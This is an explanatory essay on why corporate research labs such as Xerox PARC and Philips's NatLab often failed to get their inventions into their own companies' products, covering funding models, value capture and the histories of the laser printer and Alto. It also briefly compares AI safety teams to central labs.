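# Why corporate research labs fail to get their inventions into their own companies' products, from Xerox PARC and Bell Labs to AI safety teams

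## How research is meant to reach products inside a company

A central research lab serves a whole company and sits outside the divisions that make and sell its products. Large American manufacturers built many such labs in the twentieth century, and some of the best known produced inventions that other firms sold first or sold more successfully. Xerox, AT&T, IBM and Kodak each have at least one such case. These cases concern internal transfer, the movement of a research result into a product or process of the company that paid for the research.

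Companies also develop new products outside their central labs. A business unit, or product division, has its own products, customers and profit target, and usually its own engineers. Those engineers tend to start with a product already on sale, such as one with a part that breaks too often, and they learn fairly soon whether their work succeeded. A researcher in a central lab starts with a technical question whose answer might help several divisions or none of them.

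### Why large firms built central labs

In 1885 T. D. Lockwood, head of the patent department at American Bell Telephone, the forerunner of AT&T, was convinced that employing professional inventors would never pay. Large firms of his day bought inventions from outside and used their own laboratories mostly for testing. *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2019) gives several reasons why they began to do their own research. German chemical firms were already thriving on theirs. Outside patents were also getting harder to use. In the 1910s DuPont repeatedly failed to make viscose rayon from British patents because it lacked the scientific knowledge to understand them, and it ended up in a joint venture with the British firm Courtauld. General Electric, whose hold on electric lighting rested on a single type of lamp, opened its research laboratory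 in 1900 after German chemists invented substitutes and its rival Westinghouse bought the rights to one. Later, stricter antitrust enforcement made it harder to grow by buying other companies, which gave firms another reason to do their own research.

*The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*, by Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, argues from company data from the 1920s and 1930s that firms took up research to make up for what American universities could not yet supply. By the late 1960s Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, employed 15,000 people, about 1,200 of them with doctorates. Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), which opened in 1970, was far smaller, with about 350 staff in the mid-1980s.

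Central labs never existed only to sell their own inventions. *The Rise of Absorptive Research in Corporate America*, by Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, covers 1945 to 1980 and distinguishes a few "leaders", which tended to work at the technological frontier, from "absorbers", which did research mainly to take in discoveries made elsewhere. An absorber's lab can be useful to its company without producing a famous invention.

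Research projects run for years and have few milestones that mean anything to a non-expert, so, as Arora and colleagues point out, they survive only if someone protects them from the business units' short-term targets. But separating research from the divisions can also leave researchers out of touch with what the company sells. In *The Organization of R&D in American Corporations*, Arora, Belenzon and Rios used patent and company data to compare centralised and decentralised research. Centralised research was more scientific and broader in scope, and had more technical impact. Firms with decentralised research spent less on it and got fewer patents for the money, yet their sales grew faster and the stock market valued them more highly. These are correlations, and firms in different lines of business choose different structures, so they do not show that closing a central lab would raise a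 company's sales.

### Five steps from a result to a sale

Suppose a company makes industrial pumps, and a physicist in its central lab notices that the electrical resistance of a thin film changes when the metal beneath it starts to crack. The path from that observation to a pump that warns its owner before it breaks has five stages: the research result, a working prototype, acceptance by a receiving team, product engineering, and sale. Real projects skip stages and return to earlier ones. *Between Invention and Innovation*, a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology by a Harvard team under Lewis Branscomb and Philip Auerswald, also uses a five-stage path and warns that any such division is "arbitrary and imperfect".

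In *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States*, Mansfield (1988) compared 50 American manufacturers with 50 Japanese ones of similar size in the same industries. He worked out how the cost of a new product introduced in 1985 was divided among the stages of the work.

| Stage of the work | US firms | US running total | Japanese firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied research | 18% | 18% | 14% |
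| Product specifications | 8% | 26% | 7% |
| Prototype or pilot plant | 17% | 43% | 16% |
| Tooling, equipment and facilities | 23% | 66% | 44% |
| Manufacturing start-up | 17% | 83% | 10% |
| Marketing start-up | 17% | 100% | 8% |

On average, an American firm with a working prototype still had 57% of its spending on the product ahead of it. The sample includes only products that reached the market, so it leaves out what the firms spent on abandoned ones. The products were also physical goods, and software companies don't have to equip a factory to make theirs.

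**The result.** At first the physicist has a measurement and perhaps a draft patent. Continuing takes some months of her time and some materials. Her manager or the lab's director can say no, and often nobody outside the lab hears about the work.

**The working prototype.** The researcher fits the film to one pump on a bench and adds a circuit that gives a warning before the metal fails. Branscomb and Auerswald's team called this "proof of principle", which means showing in a research setting that a technology does something that could meet a market need if the company could make it cheaply and reliably enough. The project can still stop at this stage, either because the lab director refuses to fund a prototype, which costs far more than measurements, or because the technology doesn't work.

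**Acceptance.** The receiving team is the engineers or managers who must adopt a research result before anyone can use it. In this example they work in the pump division, and the physicist cannot give them orders. Agreeing requires almost no immediate spending, and the table has no row for it, but it commits the division to most of the spending that remains. It also takes engineers off next year's model, which customers are already waiting for. The expense counts against the division's profit target now, while any revenue comes later. The people who receive an invention may not have asked for it, either. Production staff and customers suggested only about one in six research projects at Mansfield's American firms, compared with about one in three at the Japanese firms. Sometimes there is no receiving team. Xerox had no development organisation to take over PARC's prototypes until 1976, according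 to IEEE Spectrum's *Xerox Parc's Engineers on How They Invented the Future* (1985).

A sensible division head will want what the NIST team called "reduction to practice", a working model built to fixed specifications by processes close to those of full production, so that someone can promise a cost and a date. The lab has usually stopped well short of that, with a device that works on a bench. Somebody has to pay for the work in between, which fits neither the lab's idea of research nor the division's idea of a product. The team estimated that the United States spent between $5.4 billion and $35.6 billion on this kind of work in 1998, depending on the definition. Established companies were the largest source of the money in both the low and the high estimate.

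During **product engineering**, the division has to find a supplier for the film, prove that it survives years of vibration, redesign the casing and equip a production line. Manufacturing, purchasing, quality control and finance can each stop the project, often for reasons unrelated to whether the physics is right. Stopping at this stage is expensive because the company has already paid for tooling that may have no other use.

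**Sale.** Senior executives have to approve the launch. The sales staff have to explain the new pump, even though they may earn more by selling the ones they know. Somebody has to repair it, and customers can still refuse to buy it.

Many research results can fail along this path without anyone acting foolishly. If a result had a 50% chance of getting past each of the five steps, one in 32 would become a successful product.

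Safety teams at AI developers can be compared to central labs because of the third step. A safety team studies or tests for harmful model behaviour and develops ways to prevent it. Many of its results have an effect only if someone changes the training pipeline, the sequence of data, code, objectives and computing runs that produces an AI model. Another team may hold the decision right over that pipeline (the recognised authority to approve, change or stop a step of the work). In that case the safety team, like the physicist, can show that a method works but depends on people it does not direct to adopt it. The comparison is weaker at the fifth step, because a safety method may bring in no traceable revenue, and the team may have no sales forecast to offer when it asks for the method to be adopted.

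### Four outcomes that people call failure

People say that a company "failed" with an invention when they mean quite different things.

A company may never sell what its lab invents. Xerox, for example, never sold the Notetaker, a portable computer that PARC built in 1978. Whether that was a mistake depends on what the product would have cost and earned, which nobody can now measure.

A company may also be late to sell an invention. PARC had a laser printer producing documents in 1973, and Xerox put one on the market in 1977. Ordinary product engineering accounts for some of a delay like this, and only the rest needs an explanation. A late product can still be very profitable, as the laser printer was.

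A company can also sell an invention badly. David Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation* gives the example of the Comet, a jet airliner that the British firm de Havilland brought into service several years before Boeing's 707. Its design had technical and commercial flaws, and de Havilland had committed to production too early to change course. The research had reached the market, but the last two steps had gone wrong.

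Finally, a company may let other firms sell its invention and earn money from licence fees or from shares in a spin-off, a new, legally separate company formed around the technology and at least one researcher from the parent's lab. This can be the plan from the start. Universal Oil Products, another of Teece's examples, developed refining processes for the petroleum industry and made its money by licensing them.

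Whether a transfer counts as a success can also depend on when it is judged. The British company EMI introduced its CAT scanner, an X-ray machine that produces cross-sectional images of the body, in the United States in 1973. It sold well at first, and an observer in 1975 would have called it a model of how a company turns its own research into a product. But EMI lost its lead within six years of the introduction, and by the eighth year it had left the business.

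### Creating value and capturing it

EMI's scanner created a great deal of value for patients, hospitals and the companies that took over the market. Value capture is the share of that value that the inventing company keeps, which can be small even when the invention is very valuable.

Teece traces the size of that share to three things. The first is how easily others can copy the invention, which depends on patents, secrecy and how much of the know-how can be written down. The second is timing, because designs vary widely early in an industry's life, and an imitator who improves on the pioneer's design before the market settles may end up owning the standard. The third is what he calls complementary assets: the factories, sales channels, repair services and compatible products that customers need before they can use the invention. If copying is easy and the market has settled on a design,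 profits tend to go to whoever controls those assets. IBM's 1981 personal computer, for example, was an enormous success although it contained nothing very advanced.

This matters for internal transfer because a company that invents something close to its existing business already owns many of the assets it needs. The pump maker has dealers and repair crews for pumps. If the physicist's film turned out to be most useful in aircraft wings, the company would have neither for that market, and the pump division might be reasonable to refuse the film even if someone else later got rich from it.

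Innovators in general keep very little of the value they create. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that producers captured a minuscule fraction of the benefit of technological change in the United States between 1948 and 2001 as extra profit, and that most of the benefit went to consumers. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary of his work from the National Bureau of Economic Research, puts the innovators' share at about 2.2% of the total gain to producers and consumers.

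In the pump example, if the warning film creates $1 billion of benefit over its life and the company keeps the average 2.2%, the company earns $22 million. A project that costs $30 million is then an excellent investment for society but a loss for the firm. The average can't be used to work out what Xerox or Kodak should have earned, because the share varies hugely between industries and between inventions. But it does show that the popular comparison between an inventor's income and the size of the industry that grew from the invention is useless, because almost every inventor will look like a failure.

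### How famous cases mislead

Nearly all the well-known cases of failed transfer came to light because an invention succeeded somewhere and writers traced it back to an earlier version in the lab of a company that had done little with it. Writers don't trace the origins of inventions that failed everywhere, so the managers who turned those down get no credit.

A made-up example shows how much this can distort the picture. Suppose a company's divisions review 100 prototypes, five of which would make successful products. They accept ten, including two of the five, and reject 90, including the other three. They are right about 87 of the 90 rejections, but books describe only the three errors, so the company appears to have been wrong every time. The divisions may still have judged badly overall, because one of those three inventions might have been worth more than everything the company accepted.

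Projects that were rightly dropped do appear in the records, usually in passing. PARC spent years on a machine that would read a printed page, recognise the text and transmit it separately from the pictures. The machine needed tens of thousands of integrated circuits, and PARC dropped it in 1975 because, one of its designers told IEEE Spectrum, it was nowhere near economically viable with the circuits of the time. At the drug company Merck in the 1970s, many researchers had high hopes for halofenate, a cholesterol drug already in clinical trials. Roy Vagelos, the new head of research, doubted it and gave priority to a group working on a different approach. Halofenate appears in the histories only because that group's drug, lovastatin, became a major product.

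Hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was after learning it, adds to the problem. A manager who turned down a personal computer in 1976 did not know what such machines would be used for or how cheap their parts would become. The best protection is a forecast written down before the outcome was known, but such forecasts are rare. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Unleash the Unexpected for Radical Innovation* describes one from DuPont, where managers had expected seven projects to fail because of low returns. Three of them (Tyvek, Surlyn and Clysar, all plastic materials) became clear winners, two were still in development, and DuPont had killed the other two.

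Seven projects at one company are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that some wrong refusals are real and not just a result of how writers choose their cases. In *Managing open innovation*, Chesbrough uses "false positive" for a project that looks promising but fails, and "false negative" for one that looks hopeless but would have succeeded. Most companies have rules to limit false positives, which cost money and cause embarrassment, but few do much about false negatives. A company may not discover a false negative until a competitor starts selling the product.

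## Who pays for research, the corporation or its business units

Companies pay for central labs in three main ways, which give researchers and divisions different reasons to care about the result. Depending on the method, a division head deciding on a prototype may have paid for the research or may be hearing about it for the first time.

Under a corporate levy, headquarters takes a small share of every division's revenue and passes it to the lab. Divisions cannot opt out or choose the projects. The lab's director answers to headquarters, so researchers do well by impressing senior executives, often with work that could help several parts of the company or start a new business. The steady funding lets researchers spend years on a hard problem, but it also lets them spend years on something no division wants.

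Under contract funding, a business unit pays the lab for a particular piece of work. Researchers do well if the unit's managers commission more work, so they tend to choose problems already on the unit's product plan. The manager who signed the contract has spent part of her own budget on the result and would have to explain why she didn't use it. But she is unlikely to pay for work that will take eight years or mostly help another division.

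Many companies fund research from both headquarters and the divisions, and much then depends on how headquarters gives its share. If it gives the lab a fixed sum, the lab's director can spend it on work that no division would buy. If it only adds money to projects that a division already supports, the divisions pay less for their research but still choose the topics. Researchers whose jobs depend on renewing contracts may neglect long-term work even when the money for it is secure.

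### A project that no division will buy

Suppose a company has four divisions, and its lab proposes a project that costs $10 million and would be worth $4 million to each division. The project would be worth $16 million to the company as a whole, a net gain of $6 million, but a division that paid for it alone would lose $6 million. If the lab depends on contracts from the divisions, it has to find several willing to share the cost.

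| Divisions that pay | Cost to each payer | Net result for each payer | Net result for each non-payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 | +1.5 | – |
| 3 | 3.3 | +0.7 | +4 |
| 2 | 5 | –1 | +4 |
| 1 | 10 | –6 | +4 |

The project can go ahead if all four divisions pay or if only three do. A manager who expects the other three to pay therefore gains 4 by refusing and only 1.5 by joining. If two managers refuse for this reason, the other two would each lose money by paying, so the project doesn't go ahead. Headquarters could threaten to withhold the result from any division that hadn't paid, but carrying out the threat would be wasteful, because sharing a finished result costs the company almost nothing.

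A levy of 2.5 on each division funds the project. But headquarters has to know that the project is worth 4 to each of them, and the divisions have little reason to report its value carefully. They pay the same levy whichever projects the lab picks, so a manager loses nothing by calling one of them useful. If the true value were 1 per division, the company would spend 10 to gain 4. Under a contract, the manager would have to pay for a project she called useful.

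Research benefits several divisions often enough to matter. At Philips, the Dutch electronics company, research meant for one product often proved useful for others, according to the trade magazine Bits&Chips. Europhysics News' *Long-Term University Partnerships Sought* (1993) describes how Philips also used the patents from its research for cross-licensing, in which two companies let each other use their inventions. This gave its factories more freedom in what they made. Every division benefits from such a collection of patents, but no single division would want to pay for all of it.

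### A result that no division will finish

The opposite problem can arise when headquarters pays. Suppose headquarters has already spent 10 on a research result. A division would have to spend another 20 on engineering to turn it into a product, and expects to gain only 15. The division declines, and the result stays in the lab.

If nobody else in the company would gain from the product, the division is right to refuse it, because finishing it would turn a loss of 10 into a loss of 15. The researchers may still see the refusal as obstruction. The lab made the mistake earlier, when it started work without finding out what the engineering would cost. Under a contract, the division would have faced a total bill of 30 for a gain of 15 and would have refused before anyone spent anything.

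The division's refusal harms the company only if it ignores gains to other parts of the company. Say the product would also bring in 8 for a sister division that sells supplies for it. The company would spend 20 to bring in 23, but the division doing the engineering would still lose 5. Headquarters could solve the problem by contributing a little more than 5 to the engineering. A research levy doesn't do this, since the money goes to the lab. At the American manufacturers Mansfield studied, more than half of the spending on a new product came after the prototype, so a company that pays centrally only for research leaves the division to pay the larger share.

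Some companies have shared the work of turning research into products, as IBM did in programmes that its researchers and product engineers staffed jointly. Giving an AI developer's safety team more computing power supports its experiments but does not fund the engineers who would have to turn its findings into changes to the training pipeline.

### Philips switches from a levy to contracts

Philips funded its central physics laboratory, the NatLab, from the corporate budget for decades, then changed the arrangement in a single step. *100 Years of Philips Research* (Van Delft, 2014) describes how the lab's relations with the company's divisions had shifted several times before that.

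Under Gilles Holst, who started the Philips lab in 1914, research always had some connection to a product. Hendrik Casimir, one of three directors who succeeded him in 1946, thought the lab should support the divisions' long-term plans with research that had no immediate use. He organised it by scientific discipline because he feared that organising it by product division would encourage short-term thinking. The lab turned down topics that scientists already knew enough about, including electric discharge in gases, even though Philips made good money from gas-discharge lamps. The household appliances division got little help because its products offered few openings for fundamental research.

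The divisions found this frustrating, but Philips was growing and could afford it. The lab also invented the Plumbicon television camera tube and LOCOS, a process used in making integrated circuits. Van Delft leaves open whether researchers with less freedom would have come up with either.

Eduard Pannenborg, who took over in 1972, wanted the lab to respond to the market. He ended its work on the Stirling engine, futurology and biology because the divisions weren't interested. Headquarters still funded the lab, so a levy doesn't have to produce a lab that ignores the divisions. Whether it does depends a good deal on who runs the lab and what headquarters expects of that person.

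Until 1989, Philips's Executive Board funded the company's research lab, the Natlab, directly with about 1% of turnover. The board then decided that the lab had to earn two-thirds of its budget through contracts with the product divisions. Many researchers took this as a bitter defeat. Van Gerven (*Let's not mourn the demise of the Natlab*, 2023) reports that many veterans date the end of the lab to that year. They believed the lab should develop immature ideas without much interference and hand them to the rest of the company to finish.

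Van Delft thinks the contracts strengthened the commitment between the lab and the divisions, which had been badly lacking under Casimir. His example is the lab's good collaboration with the audio and components divisions on a digital audio converter, an important part for compact disc players. But the compact disc had been on sale since 1982, and De Vries (2005), in *80 Years of Research at the Philips Natuurkundig Laboratorium (1914-1994)*, writes that the lab began moving towards "mutual commitment" with the divisions in 1972. So some of the improvement probably came before the contracts.

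After the switch, the research budget was still about 1% of sales, both in 1993 and in 2014, but the number of staff fell. A company-wide cost-cutting programme that began in 1990 required the research labs in the Netherlands and abroad to cut their staff from 4,000 to 3,300. By early 1993 they had 2,900 employees, and by 2014 about 1,500. Philips was cutting costs everywhere and later sold whole divisions, so we can't tell from these numbers what effect the contracts had.

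Some evidence suggests that the kind of work changed. K. Bulthuis, who was responsible for corporate research at Philips in 1993, told Europhysics News that it was no longer appropriate simply to hire bright people "and see what happens". Philips then had 100 to 150 contracts with universities and expected the number to double fairly soon. Universities tend to work on longer-term questions, so the company may have been looking to them for some of the research that its divisions would not buy.

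In 2023 Philips announced that it would move most of its research into the business units and keep 10% of its R&D budget for teams in Eindhoven working on "breakthrough innovations". Van Gerven argues that no arrangement could have saved the old lab, because competition had increased, shareholders had become less patient and researchers had already made the easier discoveries. He also suggests that Philips kept central research for too long. That is an opinion, and neither he nor van Delft says how many research results the divisions adopted before and after 1989, which would be the most useful figure for judging the switch.

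### What happens to patents when headquarters pays

Larger samples of companies give a better idea of how funding affects the research itself. *R&D, organization structure, and the development of corporate technological knowledge* (Argyres and Silverman, 2004) proposed that centralised research would lead to inventions with a larger and broader effect on later technology, partly because units can coordinate more easily. Citations to the companies' patents fitted this prediction. But the study compared different companies at one time, and companies that want broad research may be more likely to centralise it.

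Argyres, Rios and Silverman (2019), in *Organizational Change and the Dynamics of Innovation*, followed companies over time instead. They used a survey from 1991 to 2000 in which senior R&D executives reported how much of the research budget came from headquarters and how much from business units. To the 96 large companies with usable answers they added others from the same industries, for a total of 670 companies over 20 years. They assumed that the added companies had not changed how they funded research, and the results were similar without those companies.

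They measured a patent's breadth of impact by how widely its citations from later patents were spread across technical fields. They squared each field's share of the citations, added the squares and subtracted the total from one. A patent cited from only one field scores 0, and one with citations spread evenly over four fields scores 0.75. They applied the same formula to the earlier patents that each new patent cited to measure how widely its inventors had searched for ideas.

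Full headquarters funding was associated with about 17.8% broader impact and 8.5% broader search than no headquarters funding. The search result is less certain because, if there were no real relationship, chance would produce one at least that strong about 6% of the time, slightly above the usual 5% cut-off.

Very few companies made a change that large. In nearly 90% of the yearly observations, headquarters' share of research funding changed by less than ten percentage points. If the relationship is proportional, a company that raised the share by 15 points would broaden its impact by only about 2.7%.

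Central funding also connected more inventors. After a full move to headquarters funding, the largest group of inventors linked by joint patents included about a third more of the company's inventors than before. These new links accounted for 13% to 18% of the broader search and impact. In the seven companies that raised the headquarters share by more than 40 percentage points, the changes took three or four years to become clear and levelled off after five or six, so a new research director who centralises the budget may well leave before the patents change noticeably.

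Argyres and colleagues found no clear change in patents or in the links between inventors at the nine companies that cut headquarters' share of research funding by more than 40 percentage points. This may be because people keep working with colleagues they met under the old arrangement. If so, a company that switches to contracts could keep producing broad patents for years before the effect appeared, but nine companies are too few to distinguish a slow decline from no decline.

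None of this proves that the funding caused the changes, since companies may centralise because they already plan to broaden their research. Argyres and colleagues also point out that broader patents aren't always better for a company. A firm that sells one kind of product may do very well with narrow ones.

### Why companies withdrew from science

Large American companies did less science of their own during much of this period. *The decline of science in corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018) combines company finances with records of publications, patents and acquisitions between 1980 and 2006. It found that company scientists published less over time in a range of industries, and a change in publishing habits is unlikely to be the main explanation. The value companies got from scientific research fell, while the value of their technical knowledge, as measured by patents,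 stayed about the same. Science remained important for corporate inventions, so companies were still using it while doing less of it.

In an earlier draft, Arora and colleagues linked the decline to globalisation and to companies concentrating on fewer lines of business. The example with four divisions shows why a narrower company might cut central research. If the company sells two of its divisions, the project that costs 10 is worth only 8 to it, and headquarters should now turn it down too. The sold divisions would get the other 8 of benefit, but they no longer pay the levy. Something like this happened at Philips. According to van Gerven, it once had a specialist on almost every subject, but as it sold off divisions it had to look outside for more of its knowledge.

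Corporate labs may also have become worse than the alternatives at producing new ideas. Researchers at the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna found that after the 1970s, teams inside firms were worse than standalone teams at creating novelty.

Universities and small firms took over part of the work. In *The Changing Structure of American Innovation*, Arora and colleagues argue that they cannot fully replace corporate labs, which brought several disciplines together on the scale that large technical problems required. University research often comes in a form that companies can't easily turn into products. They conclude that the new division of labour slowed the conversion of science into products, at least for a time. This claim is about the whole economy, not about whether companies use their own labs' inventions.

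### Patents and papers do not measure adoption

These studies measure patents, papers and company value, not whether a division used a particular result. Breadth of impact can be especially misleading here because it includes citations from other companies' patents. An invention that rivals used in many fields would score very well even if the company that paid for it had ignored it.

Arora, Belenzon and Rios found that sales grew faster at firms with decentralised research. Sales growth is a slightly closer measure of adoption, but it depends on much more than whether divisions use the lab's work.

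Guler and Nerkar (2012), cited by Argyres and colleagues, found that a patent was more likely to lead to a product on the market when a drug company's inventors had close local ties. The advantage disappeared when the networks became more international. Funding could plausibly affect adoption by changing who works with whom, but their finding is about the ties between inventors, not about who paid them.

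Lenfle and Le Masson (2025), in *Back to the future of industrial research*, examined four cases of successful research at General Electric, AT&T and DuPont between 1902 and 1948. They attribute the success to two-way links between corporate research, company strategy, product development and the scientific community. If they are right, a levy can work when researchers and product engineers shape each other's plans, and contracts can fail when the division only places orders.

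But they chose successful cases, so they can't tell whether failed projects had the same links. Casimir's lab at Philips doesn't fit their explanation very well, since it produced the Plumbicon and LOCOS despite poor relations with the product divisions.

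## What Xerox sold and failed to sell from PARC

Xerox set up the Palo Alto Research Center in 1970 because it wanted to be more than a copier company. It had just bought Scientific Data Systems, which made mainframe computers, and Jack Goldman, Xerox's head of research, argued that a company in the computer business needed a computer research laboratory. In late 1969 the chairman, Peter McColough, had told financial analysts that Xerox would develop "the architecture of information". According to IEEE Spectrum, neither he nor his speechwriter had a specific definition of the phrase in mind.

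The researchers therefore had to decide for themselves what PARC was for. David Biegelsen, who joined at the start, says in Scientific American's *Getting Personal* that they needed at least a couple of years to work out what "the office of the future" meant. He had hoped for five to seven years to do something radical. Managers didn't assign projects, so a researcher with an idea had to persuade colleagues to work on it. The founders also agreed to build only systems that could serve 100 users. As a result, PARC's staff used their own inventions for their daily work years before anyone could buy them.

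Xerox stopped making mainframes in 1975, according to its *Fact Book* (Xerox, 1987). By then PARC had a working laser printer and a working personal computer. Xerox still had a large copier business that could take on the printer, but it had lost the part of the company that knew how to sell computers.

### Getting the laser printer past Xerox

A copier shines light from a page onto an electrically charged drum. The light removes the charge where the page is white, black toner powder sticks to the rest, and the drum transfers the toner to paper. In 1967 Gary Starkweather, an engineer at Xerox's lab near Rochester, New York, realised that a computer could draw the page on the drum with a laser, switching the beam on and off while a spinning, many-sided mirror swept it across the drum to form rows of dots.

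In *Birth of the laser print*, Starkweather (1997) recalled that people at Xerox were suspicious of the laser printer because it didn't make copies. Xerox already had a computer printer, which projected characters from a spinning glass drum. It had invested in 700 of these machines, and he says the early opposition came from fear that a laser printer would replace them. Customers kept the old machines after the laser printer appeared.

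Two accounts of Starkweather's move to PARC differ, though both could be true. ETHW (2012), an engineering history site, summarises Malcolm Gladwell's version, in which Starkweather's boss told him to find something else to work on. He carried on behind a black curtain and threatened to resign unless Xerox transferred him. Goldman told IEEE Spectrum that George White, a senior manager in Rochester, had asked him to take Starkweather because nobody there would listen to him.

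The mirror was a serious obstacle. Its faces had to line up to within about one arc-second (1/3,600 of a degree) or the printed lines would wobble, and mirrors that precise cost $10,000. Shortly before he left for California, Starkweather put a $5 cylindrical lens in the path of the beam. The lens bent stray rays back into line, so a mirror costing about $50 would do. The cheap lasers of the time were red, and most Xerox drums responded only to blue light. Luckily for him, Xerox had rushed a red-sensitive drum into production to rescue the 7000, a copier with a badly designed lens, and he could build his printer on that machine.

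Xerox's specialists had warned that toner would not stick to such small dots and that the drum might not respond to such short flashes. PARC bought a 500-milliwatt laser in case they were right, but found that three milliwatts was enough. The first printer ran in 1971. A later version, called EARS, served more than 100 people at PARC for about four years.

Selling the printer took much longer. In 1972 the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US weapons lab, asked for bids on five laser printers. A Xerox executive with a background in finance refused to let the company bid, because it might lose $150,000 over the life of the contract if the printers broke down as often as copiers. Early evidence already showed that printing caused far less wear than copying.

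Two years later a committee had to choose the technology for Xerox's next computer printer. The rival design displayed text on a cathode ray tube, the kind used in televisions, and focused it on the drum. Goldman thought the committee was about to choose the tube. On the Monday night before it met, he flew the vice presidents for planning and marketing to Palo Alto to see the laser printer working, and he had them back for the meeting on Wednesday morning. Starkweather remembers that the tube project had 30 people when he had two or three. Both sides had to print the same pages, including graph paper, and the tube couldn't draw a clean right angle. Goldman and Starkweather both wanted the laser to win, so their accounts may leave out good arguments for the tube.

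Goldman also wanted to sell a version of the printer built on the old 7000 copier. About 25,000 of these copiers had come back from customers at the end of their leases, and Starkweather put the cost of refurbishing one at $1,000 or $2,000. PARC had already converted about 35 of them into printers called Dovers, which went to Xerox offices and universities. Xerox chose to build on its new 9200 copier instead, which was twice as fast, and the old copiers were scrapped. It announced the new printer, the 9700, in June 1977, two years after IBM had introduced a competing printer.

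### Why the printer suited a copier company

The 9700 used the same toner and drum material as the copier it was built on. In an interview reprinted in *Personal Recollections of the Xerox 9700 Electronic Printing System*, Starkweather pointed out that IBM had to develop its own version for its printer, at much greater expense. Xerox already had factories that made the copier and staff who could repair it, so it owned most of what Teece calls the complementary assets.

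The likely customers also resembled Xerox's existing ones. Xerox (2017) describes the target as data centres that printed in very large volumes, and the company's copier business also depended on machines that produced many pages. Under the plan, each 9700 had to print 300,000 pages a month to break even. After expensive trouble with unreliable lasers, the average reached 1.5 million. At two pages a second, that is about 208 hours of printing a month.

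But the same way of judging a product made small printers look worthless. Xerox's first successful office copier, the 914, made seven copies a minute, so even running day and night it would barely have reached 300,000 pages in a month. A printer that slow can still make money through toner cartridge sales, but Starkweather says Xerox did not understand this at the time. Xerox did announce a desktop laser printer in April 1985, priced at $4,995 in its press release *Xerox Corp. Introduces New Business Systems Products*, archived by Tech Insider. But Hewlett-Packard, working with the Japanese company Canon, took the market for slower printers, and by 1997 Starkweather put its share at two-thirds.

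Not every product close to the copier succeeded. The 5700, announced in 1980, could both print and copy, and its controls appeared on a screen like the one on PARC's computer. Starkweather guessed that Xerox sold about six. People who wanted to print and people who wanted to copy got in each other's way. An engineer who had worked on the machine blamed its poor sales on a fight with the Rochester designers who preferred knobs.

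### The Alto, the Dallas division and the Star

Chuck Thacker and Ed McCreight began building the Alto in November 1972 and had one running by April 1973. It gave each user a whole computer when most computer users had to share one. Software controlled every dot on its screen, so it could show documents in different typefaces, and it connected to other machines over Ethernet, PARC's office network.

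By 1976 Xerox had about 200 Altos in use at PARC and in other divisions. The researchers proposed a version for sale, the Alto III. According to Alan Kay, one of the people behind the original machine, Xerox turned it down on 18 August 1976.

The Office Products Division in Dallas, which sold word-processing equipment, would have been an obvious team to take on the Alto III. According to *Xerox xooms toward the office of the future*, a Fortune article preserved on GUIdebook, top management kept demanding growth, but the division had no very attractive products and missed its goals. Around 1980 office products brought in about $300 million, less than 4% of Xerox's revenue. To sell the Alto III, the division's staff would have had to offer a kind of machine that no office had ever bought. The 850, which Xerox announced in October 1977, was a display typewriter with a full-page screen and was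 much easier to explain to a typing department.

The refusal also slowed the research. Kay says PARC had planned to replace its Altos after three years with machines ten times faster, but had no money to do so. Instead, researchers spent their time trying to turn finished work into products. In 1977 they shipped Altos and printers to Boca Raton, Florida, for a meeting of Xerox managers from around the world, many of whom had never met anyone from PARC. The demonstration went very well, but Goldman complained that the company still couldn't bring the machines to market.

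Larry Tesler spent a year carrying the Notetaker, PARC's portable computer, around the country to show to Xerox executives. They promised to buy 20,000 if he would first talk to a colleague in Virginia, and then to another in Connecticut, but he never got them all into one meeting.

In April 1981, Xerox finally announced the 8010 Information System, or Star, a descendant of the Alto. One workstation cost about $17,000. Three of them with a network and a printer cost more than $100,000, so the workstations made up about half the bill. An office manager could not easily buy one to see whether it helped.

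### What Apple saw in 1979

According to the Computer History Museum's *Xerox PARC*, Xerox bought a small stake in Apple in 1979, and Apple got access to Xerox technology as part of the deal. Apple's Steve Jobs visited PARC with several engineers that December. Adele Goldberg, a researcher in Kay's group, refused to demonstrate the group's software because she suspected that Apple would use the ideas, but Xerox's management overruled her. The popular story, in which Jobs took the future of computing home from PARC while Xerox failed to notice, leaves out the deal and Goldberg's objection.

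Apple was already doing similar work for two of its computers, the Lisa and the Macintosh. The visit encouraged and clearly influenced that work, but Apple's engineers wrote the Lisa's graphical interface from scratch. The mouse originated at SRI, a research institute in nearby Menlo Park, not at PARC. Doug Engelbart invented it there, and Tesler saw a demonstration in 1966, four years before PARC opened.

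Apple probably learned more from hiring PARC's people than from a demonstration. Mark Bernstein, then PARC's president, says in ABC News' *Xerox's Research Arm Now a Business, Execs Say* that Apple used former PARC employees to make its own version of the interface. Tesler left for Apple in 1980, after meeting some of its engineers and concluding that PARC no longer had all the best people. By then he had spent a year failing to interest Xerox in the Notetaker, so it's hard to attribute his departure to the visit.

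Owning Apple shares let Xerox profit if Apple succeeded with Xerox's ideas. But its stake was too small to capture much of that profit, and the shares did nothing for the Xerox divisions that might have sold the Star.

### How much of this was a mistake?

*Fumbling the Future*, by Douglas Smith and Robert Alexander, is subtitled *How Xerox Invented, then Ignored, the First Personal Computer*. "Ignored" is too strong, because Xerox put Altos in several divisions and later sold the Star. The case against Xerox is still serious, and it doesn't depend on anyone having foreseen the personal computer industry.

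Xerox announced in 1969 that it wanted to change how offices handled information. By 1976 it had a working example at PARC, with electronic mail, a network and a printer. PARC had given Altos to its secretaries early on, so the daily users were not all engineers. But Xerox had no plan for what to do if the research succeeded, and after refusing the Alto III it took almost five years to offer customers anything similar. By then many of the people who understood the machines were leaving. Jim Mitchell, who joined PARC in 1971, said it was frustrating to watch Apple release the Lisa when PARC had better prototypes.

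MIT Technology Review (1999) blames Xerox's loyalty to paper and calls the company's hostility to PARC's ideas perhaps its biggest blunder. Some of the evidence points to confusion more than hostility. Warren Teitelman, a PARC researcher, admitted that he and his colleagues had taken a "detached view and assumed that someone was going to pick it up". They had also encouraged other employees to think of them as superior. Xerox protected PARC's budget through a recession in the early 1970s, while other computer companies nearby cut staff.

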